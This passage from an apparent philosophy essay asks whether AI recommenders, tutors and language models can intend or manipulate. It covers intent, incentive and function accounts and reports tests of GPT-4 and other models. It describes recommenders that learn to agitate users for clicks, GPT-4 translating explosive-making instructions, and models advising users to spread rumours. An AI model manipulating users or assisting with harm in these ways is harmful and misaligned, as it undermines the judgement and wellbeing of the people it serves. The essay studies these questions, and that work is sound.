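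The intended result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. The conditions also do not mention consciousness, but this may depart from legal practice less than it seems to. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law uses intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been a simple report on inner mental states.

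The second half of the aim condition is very broad. A car that leaves the garage is more likely to hit someone than one that stays there, but it does not aim at a collision. Ashton defended the condition as a reflection of how courts infer purpose from conduct, but dropped it in a later version. That version uses a counterfactual test, under which an agent aims at a result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce it.

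Exploration also fails to qualify on this account. Ashton doubts that an explorer intends the results of its actions, because the point of exploring is to find out what those results are.

The knowledge condition causes more trouble. Suppose the recommender in the two-post example has learned only the expected clicks from each post. It can observe clicks and its choice raises them, so it plausibly intends clicks. But it cannot observe or infer mood, so it does not directly intend to agitate anyone. Ashton also counts as intended anything an action must cause in order to reach an intended result. On a strict reading of "must", agitation doesn't qualify that way either, because 30% of calm users click the second post too.

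*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free learners, which learn which actions lead to reward but not how those actions work, can have intent. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition: someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. Reward can stand in for wanting, and training makes an action more likely when it has led to the rewarded result. The paper concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far. Even if we accept that the two-post recommender has such a belief, its reward covers only clicks. The agitation is a means to those clicks, and the recommender doesn't represent it.

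Ashton has another category, oblique intent, for side effects. An agent obliquely intends a result if it intends something else and is almost certain that the result will come with it. For example, a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance may think it will probably fail, but he knows the passengers will die if it works, so he obliquely intends their deaths. In a companion paper, Ashton (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and a related one to a similar case, and shows that neither counts the deaths as directly intended. Oblique intent could also cover the distress that a more detailed diagram separates from attention, but only if the recommender has some estimate of distress.

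### The guarantee test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In the simplest version of its definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, a woman who waters her plants to make them grow wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

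The test separates aims from side effects. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy his neighbour's car. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

It also gives sensible answers about Joan and the stranger in the shop. If Joan's relatives already felt guilty, she would presumably stop sending extravagant gifts, so she intends their guilt, whatever she tells herself. The stranger would have walked down the same aisle even if Daniel's longing for a drink had been certain to return that day, so the stranger did not intend to revive it. Likewise, a recommender that chooses posts by tossing a coin would keep doing so even if its users were already certain to be influenced, so it does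 not intend the influence.

The recommender that earns a point for each of the two clicks shows the provocative post because it brings 1.02 expected clicks. Now suppose that whichever post users see, they are guaranteed to end up in the mood the provocative post would cause, with 80% agitated. The neutral post then brings 1.12 expected clicks, 0.5 from the first click and 0.62 from the second. Since this is more than 1.02, the recommender no longer has any reason to prefer the provocative post, which means, by the guarantee test, that it intended the agitation.

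This calculation keeps the effect on mood and changes the post, whereas the one for an instrumental control incentive kept the post and removed its effect. The two can give different answers. If the provocative post agitates only 30% of users, the recommender does best with the neutral post, and it still has an instrumental control incentive on mood. But suppose users were certain to have the mood the neutral post leaves them in, whichever post they saw. The provocative post would then earn 0.4 + 0.34 = 0.74, still less than the neutral post's 0.84, so the recommender would still show the neutral post. It therefore did not choose that post in order to keep users calm.

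Ward and colleagues distinguish intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from influencing the variable. They prove that both have the same graphical test, a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. A diagram without such a path rules out intent, but establishing intent also requires the model's probabilities and utilities.

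### Several reasons and several kinds of user

The simple version fails when an agent acts for more than one reason. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. No single benefit would persuade her to donate. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter, which she doesn't care about. If the tax deduction alone were certain whether or not she donated, she might still donate for the other two reasons, so the simple version would wrongly imply that she did not intend to get it. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if they were all certain anyway, provided that no smaller set would do so. The newsletter never belongs to such a set.

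This refinement matters for recommenders with mixed reasons. Suppose users click the provocative post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, so that it earns 0.6 + 0.62 = 1.22. If only the mood is guaranteed, the neutral post earns 1.12, which is no longer enough to match the provocative post. If only the first click is guaranteed at the provocative post's rate, the neutral post earns 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94. If both are guaranteed, the neutral post earns 1.22, the same as the provocative post. The recommender therefore intends both the first click and the agitation.

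Yet it would have shown this post even if the post had left no more users agitated than the neutral one, because the post's score would still have been higher, at 0.94 to 0.84. Under Ashton's later counterfactual, the agitation is therefore not intended, since removing it does not change the choice. Ward and colleagues' answer, that it is intended, seems closer to ordinary usage. Someone who takes a job for the salary and the company car intends to have the car, even if the salary alone would have persuaded him. But anyone who wants intent to cover only the effects that changed the choice will prefer Ashton's answer.

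A further refinement deals with chance. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders in by itself. The spy wanted that to happen but did not intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore relate intent to particular settings, or ways the chance events can turn out, and count only the settings needed to remove the agent's reason to act.

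Suppose the provocative post in the original two-post example agitates the 10% of users whom the neutral post would also have agitated, plus another 70%. Guaranteeing the mood of the first group changes nothing, because either post would agitate them. The recommender therefore intentionally agitates only people in the other 70%.

Taken literally, the settings also include the luck that decides each click. So if a user becomes agitated but would have ignored the second post in any mood, the recommender did not intentionally agitate her, even though it showed her the first post for the same reason it showed it to everyone else. This is in tension with Ashton's requirement that intent should not depend on success. The tension disappears if the recommender's score for each user is the probability of a click instead of the click itself, but this is another case where the verdict depends on modelling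 choices.

Put formally, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$, in the settings $W$, if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,U\,] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\,U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\,]$$

and no smaller set of variables or settings satisfies this inequality. The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy, 1.02 in the example. The right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings, the variables took the values that $\pi$ would have given them. In the example, that is 1.12.

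The probabilities and utilities in this formula are the agent's own. In an old philosophical example, Louis drives to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car from nerves, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

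Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They use Halpern's definition of an actual cause. Roughly, the outcome would not have happened without the cause if certain other facts were held fixed. For example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his if she had not. The bottle would have shattered either way, but if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, it would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the actual cause. The proof implies that an agent cannot intentionally cause what it believes it cannot influence.

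### Two ways to keep someone watching

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to a recommender, adapting an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans. A user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches if the content matches her preference or is addictive, and otherwise doesn't. The recommender scores 1 if she watches and 0 if not. Two policies always score 1. The helpful one shows each user the genre she prefers, and the addictive one shows everyone addictive content.

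Ward and colleagues conclude that a recommender using the addictive policy intentionally causes the user to watch, since any other policy would do just as well if the user were certain to watch. The same reasoning applies to the helpful policy. Always showing comedy earns 0.5 on average, but it would earn 1, as much as the helpful or addictive policy, if users who prefer drama were certain to watch. Under either policy, then, the recommender intends drama lovers to watch. A cinema manager also intends to affect people's behaviour, and that intention does not make either the manager or the recommender manipulative.

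If the helpful policy is the only alternative, the definition attributes no intention to the addictive policy. The two policies are tied at 1, so the inequality holds without fixing any outcome and the smallest set is empty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner advise adding the moral choice to the alternatives. In their own example, this reveals the intention of an agent who saves one person rather than two to spare his new shoes. Here, under their definition, it would leave the recommender with no intention. The definition does not require comparing the addictive policy with one that does worse, though that comparison seems right because we want to know what the recommender gains by showing addictive content.

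The two policies differ in how they get people to watch, and the model has no variable for that. One could add a variable for craving, which addictive content produces and which makes a user watch whatever comes up. If drama lovers were certain to have the craving, always showing comedy would earn 1. Compared with that policy, the addictive policy intends the craving, while the helpful policy produces none. As with mood in the two-post example, the manipulative part of the intention concerns a state of mind that the system uses as a means, so a diagram that runs straight from content to watching cannot represent it.

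The example also shows a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intended outcomes. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. This gives the recommender its highest possible reward, but the recommender cannot influence when it happens. Because their third definition counts only the best possible outcome as intended, the recommender would intend the "watching" that occurs while she sleeps but not the watching it brings about by choosing content. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it would intend only the watching it brings about.

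### Reading intention off behaviour

These definitions require knowing the agent's utilities and its picture of the world. For most trained systems, nobody knows that picture, and the utilities may differ from the training objective, so Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. A system behaviourally intends an outcome when it would change its policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, again with the smallest set of outcomes and settings. Applying this version requires knowing what policy the system would adopt under various changes to its environment, but not knowing its utilities.

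They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system is robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts the best policy under every such change. Fixing outcomes at the values a policy would have produced anyway leaves that policy's score unchanged. So if an optimal system abandons the policy once those outcomes are fixed, the alternative must be at least as good, which is what the inequality requires. Conversely, if the alternative has become better, an optimal system switches to it. If the two are tied, optimality does not force a switch, so the theorem also assumes that the system chooses a policy over the alternative only when the policy earns strictly more.

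Trained systems often violate these assumptions. In Ward and colleagues' recommender, all policies do equally well once watching is certain, and a real recommender might keep showing addictive content because nothing pushes it to stop. The problem is more serious after training has ended. Suppose an outside event leaves 80% of users agitated whichever post they see. A recommender with a frozen policy and no sign of the change will keep showing the provocative post, so by the behavioural test it never intended to agitate anyone. If it resumes training under the new conditions, it will learn to show the neutral post, and the same test will then imply that it did intend to agitate users.

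Whether a system acts for the sake of its influence depends on whether "the system" means the frozen policy alone or also the training that shaped it. Incentive-based accounts base purpose on what training rewards, which is a reason to include the training. But the intent then belongs partly to the training procedure, rather than wholly to the program the user encounters.

The behavioural definition is also broad. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor switches off when rain has soaked the soil, so by this definition it intends wet soil. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may ascribe intent to anything that adapts, and say that it is more appropriate the better one can model the system as a rational agent. This breadth may be less of a problem for manipulation than it seems, because few simple devices adapt to whether a person is already agitated or persuaded.

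Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, propose a different account that also relies only on observable behaviour. They draw five marks of intentional action from neuroscience and translate them into information theory, so that an action can be more or less intentional:

- Conflict: how hard it is to predict the action from the agent's surroundings.
- Cognitive control: how far cues in the surroundings made the action less likely, although the agent performed it anyway.
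- Memory: how much the agent's past actions reveal about its next one.
- Endogeny: how loosely the action depends on any single stimulus.
- Pattern complexity: how far it depends on complex patterns in the surroundings.

No mark is enough by itself, since someone who picks actions by throwing a die is also hard to predict. A recommender that always shows the same post in the same situation scores zero on conflict, even if clicks are its only goal. More importantly for manipulation, the account provides little information about an agent's goals. It might establish that a recommender chose a post intentionally, but not that it chose the post in order to agitate people.

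### Trying the test on trained systems

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Having the coin within reach did not change what it did, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them, and stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was in front of it.

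This result is important for incentive-based accounts because getting the coin was the goal of the game for both agents, but only one acted for the sake of it. The first agent's training did not distinguish getting the coin from running to the right, since running to the right had always led to the coin. Likewise, a recommender trained to raise watch time might have learned to pursue something that only correlated with watch time in its training data, in which case it would be a mistake to infer its intent from the training objective. Ward and colleagues caution that their experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, because in principle one should check every combination of outcomes, which is infeasible.

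They also tested GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the substance of the reply changed. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call emergency services. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under this test, GPT-4 had intended its first reply to get him to call for help.

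In another trial they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user first toward "monkey" and then toward "banana". By the test, GPT-4 intended both words, the first as a means to the second. This is a harmless example of the pattern that matters for manipulation, in which a system gets one response from a person in order to get another.

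The test gave an odd result in one trial. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, so by the test GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the extra sentence led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

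Either way, besides guaranteeing an outcome, the added sentence gave the model new information or pointed it to information it already had. Any attempt to test a chatbot for manipulative intent by conversation will have this problem. For example, telling the chatbot that the user already trusts it may also suggest that someone is testing it or that the user is easy to fool. A recommender is easier to test in this respect, because one can simulate users whose mood does not depend on the posts and retrain the recommender on them.

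Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, ran the test on a larger scale. They used GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions, each with a follow-up in which the outcome of a given answer had already happened. For example, a user has a headache, and in the follow-up has already taken a painkiller. A model showed an intention to help if it chose a helpful answer and then, in the follow-up, switched to a different helpful one. Because any model may change an answer at random, they measured how consistently it did this over many questions. Larger models scored higher, and the largest had nearly perfect scores. But a small model could score badly because it failed to take in the new information, so a low score does not show that it had no aim.

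The questions about unethical means came closer to manipulation. In one, the model had to help a user get a better job when the only suitable job belonged to the user's superior, and it could advise spreading rumours about him. The follow-up removed that restriction, so the rumours were no longer needed. A model that recommended them only when they were needed counted as intending them. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to show this pattern, and a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama was the least likely. But that Llama model and a smaller one scored low on unethical intent because they usually chose the unethical option in both versions, whether or not it served the goal.

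## Function: influence that exists because it works

In accounts based on function, a function is an effect that helps explain why a feature or behaviour exists or persists, whether or not anyone planned it. A system can therefore have functions without a mind, and can keep them after it stops learning. For example, a recommender with a frozen policy does not intend to agitate its users by the behavioural test, but it shows them provocative posts only because agitated users clicked more during training.

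The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "design stance" for explaining and predicting a system's behavior by what the system is for. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven can predict that it will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip, if she assumes it works as designed. People take the same stance toward hearts and kidneys, although nobody designed them.

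What a trained system is "for" is ambiguous, because what its designers intended can differ from what training selected. The engineers of the video app built the recommender to find clips that people would like, but training gradually shaped it into something that keeps people watching. When it shows an unemployed man gloomy clips at midnight, it is doing what training selected it to do, even though the engineers wanted something else.

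*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that people's purposes should determine a system's function, though the paper is about what the internal states of AI models represent. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if it learned only to predict the next word. Its parts get their functions from what they contribute, including parts that nobody understands. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

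The paper prefers this kind of function because researchers who look inside AI models mostly want to know how the parts serve the tasks people now use the model for. Training may have given those parts different roles. This priority is sensible for someone repairing a model, but someone looking for manipulation is interested in that difference. If only people's purposes counted, the man's gloom would be a defect of the app, like a frozen screen. But training makes the gloom more common because it leads to reward, which isn't true of frozen screens.

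### Functions by selection

In Larry Wright's classic definition from the 1970s, a thing's function is an effect that results from the thing being there and explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that is not why animals have them, so thumping is not their function.

This definition is too broad. A pebble in a stream may prop up a rock, which in turn keeps the current from washing the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, but few people would call that its function. Ruth Millikan excludes such cases by requiring a history of copying and selection, which the pebble lacks. Today's hearts have such a history because they descend from earlier hearts that helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood.

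Learning can play a role in recommenders similar to that of natural selection in organisms, even though recommenders don't reproduce. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, considers the idea that a history of learning or selection can set a standard for whether something succeeds or fails at what it does. A heart can fail at pumping because it has such a history, whereas nothing a glacier does counts as a mistake because it has none.

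Q-learning shows how a behaviour gets such a history. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it receives a reward $R$, finds itself in a new situation $s'$, and adjusts the old estimate in the direction of this error:

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. As Butlin explains, the formula passes credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

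In the two-post example, with no discounting, credit from the second click raises the provocative post's estimate above the neutral post's. If the provocative post had left users as calm as the neutral one does, its estimate would have stayed lower, and the recommender would not have learned to show it. Agitating users therefore helps explain why the recommender shows the post. This holds even if the recommender doesn't represent anyone's mood, whereas under Ashton's knowledge condition the agitation wasn't directly intended because the recommender had no knowledge of mood.

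Having a function still requires much less than having an intention. A heart has a function but, as Butlin notes, it isn't an agent. Anyone who replaces intent with function in an account of manipulation has to show that function is an adequate substitute.

### A test for the stranger in the shop

Part of that work was to separate manipulation from accidental influence, such as the longing the stranger in the shop stirred in Daniel. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson propose that a behaviour manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence.

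One of their cases is a streak of mud. Suppose it lies across a footpath, looks like a snake and sends a nervous walker home. It changes her feelings and plans without giving her a good reason, but it doesn't manipulate her, because rain and a passing tractor put it there and it would be there whatever it looked like. The stranger doesn't manipulate anyone either, because they came to the shop to buy groceries. But if a wine merchant hired people who looked like customers' former partners to walk the aisles, because sales rose whenever they did, the same walk would meet the condition.

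Advertising meets this condition for at least some of its effects. Firms repeat the advertisements that sell and drop the others, so an advertisement's power to make people want things helps explain why a firm keeps running it, even if nobody there knows what makes it work. Wood was concerned that advertising narrows how people think about their lives, and it is less clear whether the condition covers this effect. If narrower thinking makes people buy more, it helps keep the advertisements running. If it only accompanies the buying, it is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart.

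The Facebook algorithm shows a post because similar posts have tended to hold people's attention, so its influence on attention meets the condition. Its influence on anger meets the condition only if anger helped those posts hold attention. Evidence that users have become angrier is therefore not enough to show that making them angry is a function of the algorithm.

Meeting the condition isn't enough for manipulation. A stop sign stands at a crossing because it makes drivers stop, and nobody objects to that.

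### Old concept, loose talk or new concept

Function distinguishes the algorithm from the mud, but many people still think that manipulators must intend their influence. Pepp and colleagues consider three responses: arguing that machines fit the current concept of manipulation, treating talk of manipulative machines as loose speech, and revising the concept in light of its purposes.

A defender of the current concept could say that intent is just the most familiar way for a behaviour to occur because of its influence. Joan gives gifts because they make her relatives feel guilty, and her motive connects the guilt to the gifts. In the algorithm, training connects the influence to the behaviour. People also naturally say that algorithms manipulate them, but this usage is weak evidence, since philosophers such as Baron take the same word to imply intent, and ordinary speakers may not have had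 algorithms in mind when they learned it.

Loose talk of what a system "wants" is easier to defend. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) says that YouTube's recommender metaphorically "wants" people to spend more time on the site, and that an explanation of what the system optimises for supports the metaphor. This limits when the metaphor applies, because no similar explanation would support the claim that the mud wanted the walker to go home. But people who complain about manipulation usually mean it literally, and if "manipulation" is a metaphor, they need another way to say what is wrong.

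How to revise the concept of manipulation depends on what people need it for. Intent matters little if they need to spot influences that have adapted to get past their judgement, because such influences keep coming back whether or not anyone means them to. But if people also use the concept to assign blame, dropping intent could lead them to blame someone who doesn't deserve it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* argues that the word "manipulation" is valuable partly because it tells us something about the ethics of a case as well as describing it, so a revision can't simply remove blame from the concept.

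Revision seems the most candid of these strategies, since its proponents admit that the ordinary concept may not settle the matter. Millikan set a precedent in the theory of function by contrasting her project with analyses of everyday phrases such as "in order to". A theorist of manipulation can do the same, provided that she doesn't then appeal to everyday usage when it agrees with her.

### Where function and incentive part

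An incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain from influencing someone, while a function concerns why the actual behaviour exists. The two coincide in the two-post example as Q-learning would normally solve it, but they can differ in several ways.

Suppose the recommender starts with both estimates at zero, always shows the post with the higher estimate, and breaks ties in favour of the neutral post. The first click raises the neutral post's estimate above zero, so the recommender never tries the provocative post. The provocative post still scores higher on the objective, at 1.02 to 0.84, so there is an incentive to provoke people, but there is no provocative behaviour that could have a function.

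If the engineers make the recommender occasionally try a random post, the first provocative post still has no function, since its effect on users does not explain why the recommender showed it. Later ones acquire a function as clicks raise the estimate. This fits Carroll and colleagues' view that influence during exploration is accidental. As with many habits, there is no exact moment when the influence stops being an accident.

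A function can also outlast the incentive. If users tire of provocation and agitated users no longer click more than calm ones, a recommender with a frozen policy will keep provoking them because provocation used to increase clicks. Whether provocation still has its old function depends on how far back the relevant history goes, and some philosophers count only recent selection. This question rarely comes up if engineers retrain the recommender every night, since its policy would soon adjust to the change in clicks.

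Copied text is a harder case. Butlin distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's outputs don't affect what it sees next. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training adjusted AlexNet until it tended to give the right label, and it never selected a label for its later effects.

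Learning to predict text gives a language model no incentive to change people's beliefs, even if it learns to write like a swindler. At first sight, fooling people isn't a function of the letters it writes either.

But swindlers reuse the phrases in their letters that bring in money, so some phrases are common in the training text because people fall for them. When the model writes one of these phrases to a pensioner, the phrase is there partly because it has fooled people before. Millikan's theory bases functions on copying, so it gives some support to the idea that function can pass from the text to the model when the model copies a phrase, even though incentive can't.

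If a model can inherit a function by copying phrases that persist because they influence people, function would better explain a common worry about language models. But the purpose seems to belong to the phrase more than to the model, just as a parrot that repeats a salesman's pitch isn't trying to sell anything. The link between the phrase's past success and the model's use of it is also remote. If any distant cause counted, nearly everything would have a function, so anyone who defends inherited functions has to say how direct the explanation must be. If further training rewards the model when people give in, the model's own training history directly connects its influence on people to its behavior.

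### The good tutor

Neither incentive nor function separates manipulation from good teaching. Suppose a program tutors pupils in mathematics and earns a point for each question they answer correctly in a test a week later. Many pupils believe that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, because they add the tops and the bottoms separately. The tutor has learned to point out that 2/7 is smaller than 1/3, so their method makes the number smaller when they add a quarter. The pupils see that this can't be right and give up the method.

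Training rewarded this change of belief, and the tutor makes the remark because it produces that change. Suppose the tutor also leaves out the remark when pupils have already given up the method. Then the incentive, the function and the behavioural intention are all present, yet the tutor has only given pupils a good reason to change their minds.

Manipulation excludes rational persuasion by definition, so the tutor is not manipulative, but this leaves open how to apply the exclusion to a program. The same reward could have produced a tutor that tells anxious pupils their classmates are laughing at them, so that they memorise the right method out of shame. If both tutors' pupils do equally well on tests, the tutors earn the same reward, so an incentive-based account needs something else to distinguish them.

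### Indifference to reasons

*Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person influenced. The first condition excludes accidents, since the influence must have a purpose. The second excludes influence whose means were chosen to show the person what reasons she has.

The purpose of an influence can be its function. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription. The design exists because it locks customers in, which can be true even if no person or group intended it. Klenk's view can therefore cover the automated A/B test, where nobody had to choose the deceptive page for being deceptive.

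Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, traces the manipulativeness of such influence to a lack of concern. He compares it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, whereas a liar wants people to believe something false. Klenk's account differs greatly from Noggle's, which clears the video app's recommender of manipulation because it has no view about what its user should feel. For Klenk, that lack is close to being what makes the recommender manipulative.

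The view also covers manipulation that isn't hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a case from Moti Gorin in which Adams and Wilson compete for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness. The view counts this as manipulation because Adams isn't trying to show Wilson a reason to drink.

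For Klenk, the choice of means matters more than the goal. FICO, the company behind a credit score that over 90% of American lenders use, publishes information about how the score works. Whether it manipulates anyone depends on why it explains the score in a particular way, not on whether it publishes the information because the law requires it or because openness is right. Klenk imagines an organisation that explains itself through videos rather than text. It manipulates people if it picks videos because they will make people like the organisation, even if the videos turn out to be informative, but not if it picks them because they help people understand.

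The same reasoning applies to a politician, also from Gorin, who gives voters sound arguments only because they happen to win votes. Klenk thinks she still manipulates the voters in a sense, since she would drop the arguments as soon as something else worked better. Many people will find this too harsh. The voters have heard good reasons and can weigh them, so it's odd to say that they were not rationally persuaded. If manipulation is something other than rational persuasion, as it is usually understood to be, then the politician acts manipulatively but doesn't succeed in manipulating anyone.

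The good tutor gives pupils a real reason when it shows them that 2/7 is less than 1/3, but perhaps it does so only because the remark raises test scores. If so, it resembles the politician, and Klenk's answer to the objection seems to imply that both the good tutor and the cruel one are manipulative.

Klenk softens this requirement. The aim of revealing reasons need not be the only or main motive, as long as it helps cause the choice of means and would keep doing so in a range of different circumstances. A human teacher who wants to finish the lesson on time can also want her pupils to understand. Klenk observes that teaching often begins by just getting pupils to perform a task and moves toward understanding later, so demanding that every step reveal a reason would be unrealistic.

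Researchers can test this in a program by making a shortcut slightly more effective than the real explanation, retraining the tutor, and seeing whether it switches to the shortcut. A tutor that abandons reasons for such a small gain was indifferent to them. This resembles the guarantee test, but it varies how useful the means is and leaves the outcome uncertain.

### Is a score for effects indifferent by construction?

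One shortcut is to infer indifference from the training objective without applying the test. Training selects whatever raises the score. If the score counts only an effect, such as minutes watched or questions answered, revealing reasons adds nothing to the score beyond its contribution to that effect. The argument concludes that the aim of revealing reasons can't explain anything the system learned to do, so all its purposeful influence on people is manipulative. Klenk comes close to this argument when he says that YouTube's recommender is unconstrained in how it reaches its goal, and that the aim of revealing reasons explains none of its output.

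The argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because an effect can help explain behaviour even if the score doesn't count it. Agitating users was a function of the provocative post because the post got clicks that way, even though the score counted only clicks and the recommender never represented agitation. By the same reasoning, revealing a reason can be a function of the tutor's remark. Suppose the test contains unfamiliar questions that pupils can answer only if they understand fractions. The remark then raises scores by showing pupils why their method fails, and that is part of why the tutor makes it.

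Klenk could answer that revealing reasons explains the remark only as long as it works, as with the politician. That is a fair distinction, but it concerns how stable the behaviour is. We can't infer this just from the fact that the score counts only effects, because it also depends on the test, the pupils and the shortcuts available.

Real training can also directly constrain how a system gets its results. Suppose 70% of pupils pass a test after a real explanation and 75% after a memorised trick, and each pass earns the tutor one point. A tutor scored only on passes learns to teach the trick. If teachers also mark the tutor's explanations, and each one that shows why the method works earns an extra 0.1 points, the real explanation earns an average of 0.80 points per pupil and the trick 0.75. The tutor would then switch to the trick only if it raised the pass rate by more than ten percentage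 points.

The size of the extra reward measures how much effectiveness the tutor will give up to provide reasons, which is roughly what Klenk's softened condition requires. But the reward works only as well as the teachers' marking, because training will select for impressing teachers if they reward explanations that merely sound like reasons.

Training data can also constrain the means a system uses. If the tutor began as a language model, it learned from textbooks whose writers chose their explanations partly to help readers understand. If a copied swindle keeps its function, so does a copied proof. An account that classifies the model as manipulative because of what it copied from swindlers should therefore also consider what it copied from teachers.

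A system can meet these constraints and still be manipulative. A recommender forbidden to show violent clips can choose among other means solely to increase viewing time. The redesigned objectives of Farquhar and colleagues have a similar limit. They stop a recommender from gaining by changing users' preferences, but they don't reward it for helping users think. Klenk's condition requires the aim of revealing reasons, so the absence of a worse aim isn't enough.

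This makes the condition very hard for entertainment recommenders to meet. If training rewarded only watching, a recommender that shows each user her preferred genre is as indifferent to reasons as one that shows addictive content. If showing a drama lover a drama counts as revealing a reason to watch it, defenders of the addictive recommender can argue that craving is a reason too. Klenk doesn't specify exactly what revealing a reason involves, and he treats the risk of counting too many AI systems as manipulative as a challenge for the view.

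Klenk has also become less sure that indifference applies to machines. He once thought that technology was manipulative simply because it cannot care about people's reasons. He now suspects that this inability might mean the question of manipulativeness doesn't apply to technology, just as a rock is neither concerned nor unconcerned. The functional reading avoids this problem only if the system could have had the function of revealing reasons. A tutor plainly could, but it's harder to say what that function would be for an algorithm that orders songs.

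### Manipulated without a manipulator

Klenk has another proposal that doesn't require machines to be manipulative. He separates manipulative behaviour, which is what a manipulator does, from manipulated behaviour, which is what happens to the victim. Behaviour, which for Klenk includes mental states such as beliefs and desires, is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

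Iago wrongs Othello by deceiving him into believing that Desdemona has betrayed him. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, that would be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would be true, but he would still have been manipulated because of how he came to hold it. Othello's situation would be the same if Iago were a machine without intentions, because a person can be manipulated without intent as long as he is wronged.

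The phrase "in the right way" excludes some injustices. In an example from David Enoch, kidnappers keep a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she comes to love playing it. The kidnapping helped cause this love, but Klenk doesn't count the love as manipulated, since she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. He leaves a full account of relevant explanation for later work.

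Klenk uses Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as knowers, to show that an injustice doesn't need a culprit. For example, women in the 1970s often lacked shared words for sexual harassment, so they could hardly make sense of it or tell others about it. Particular people may have helped create that gap, but we can explain its effects without finding them. Similarly, if people are entitled to the truth and a recommender leads some of them to believe that the 2020 American election was rigged, then the violation of that entitlement explains their belief, and they have been manipulated regardless of the recommender's aim, if any.

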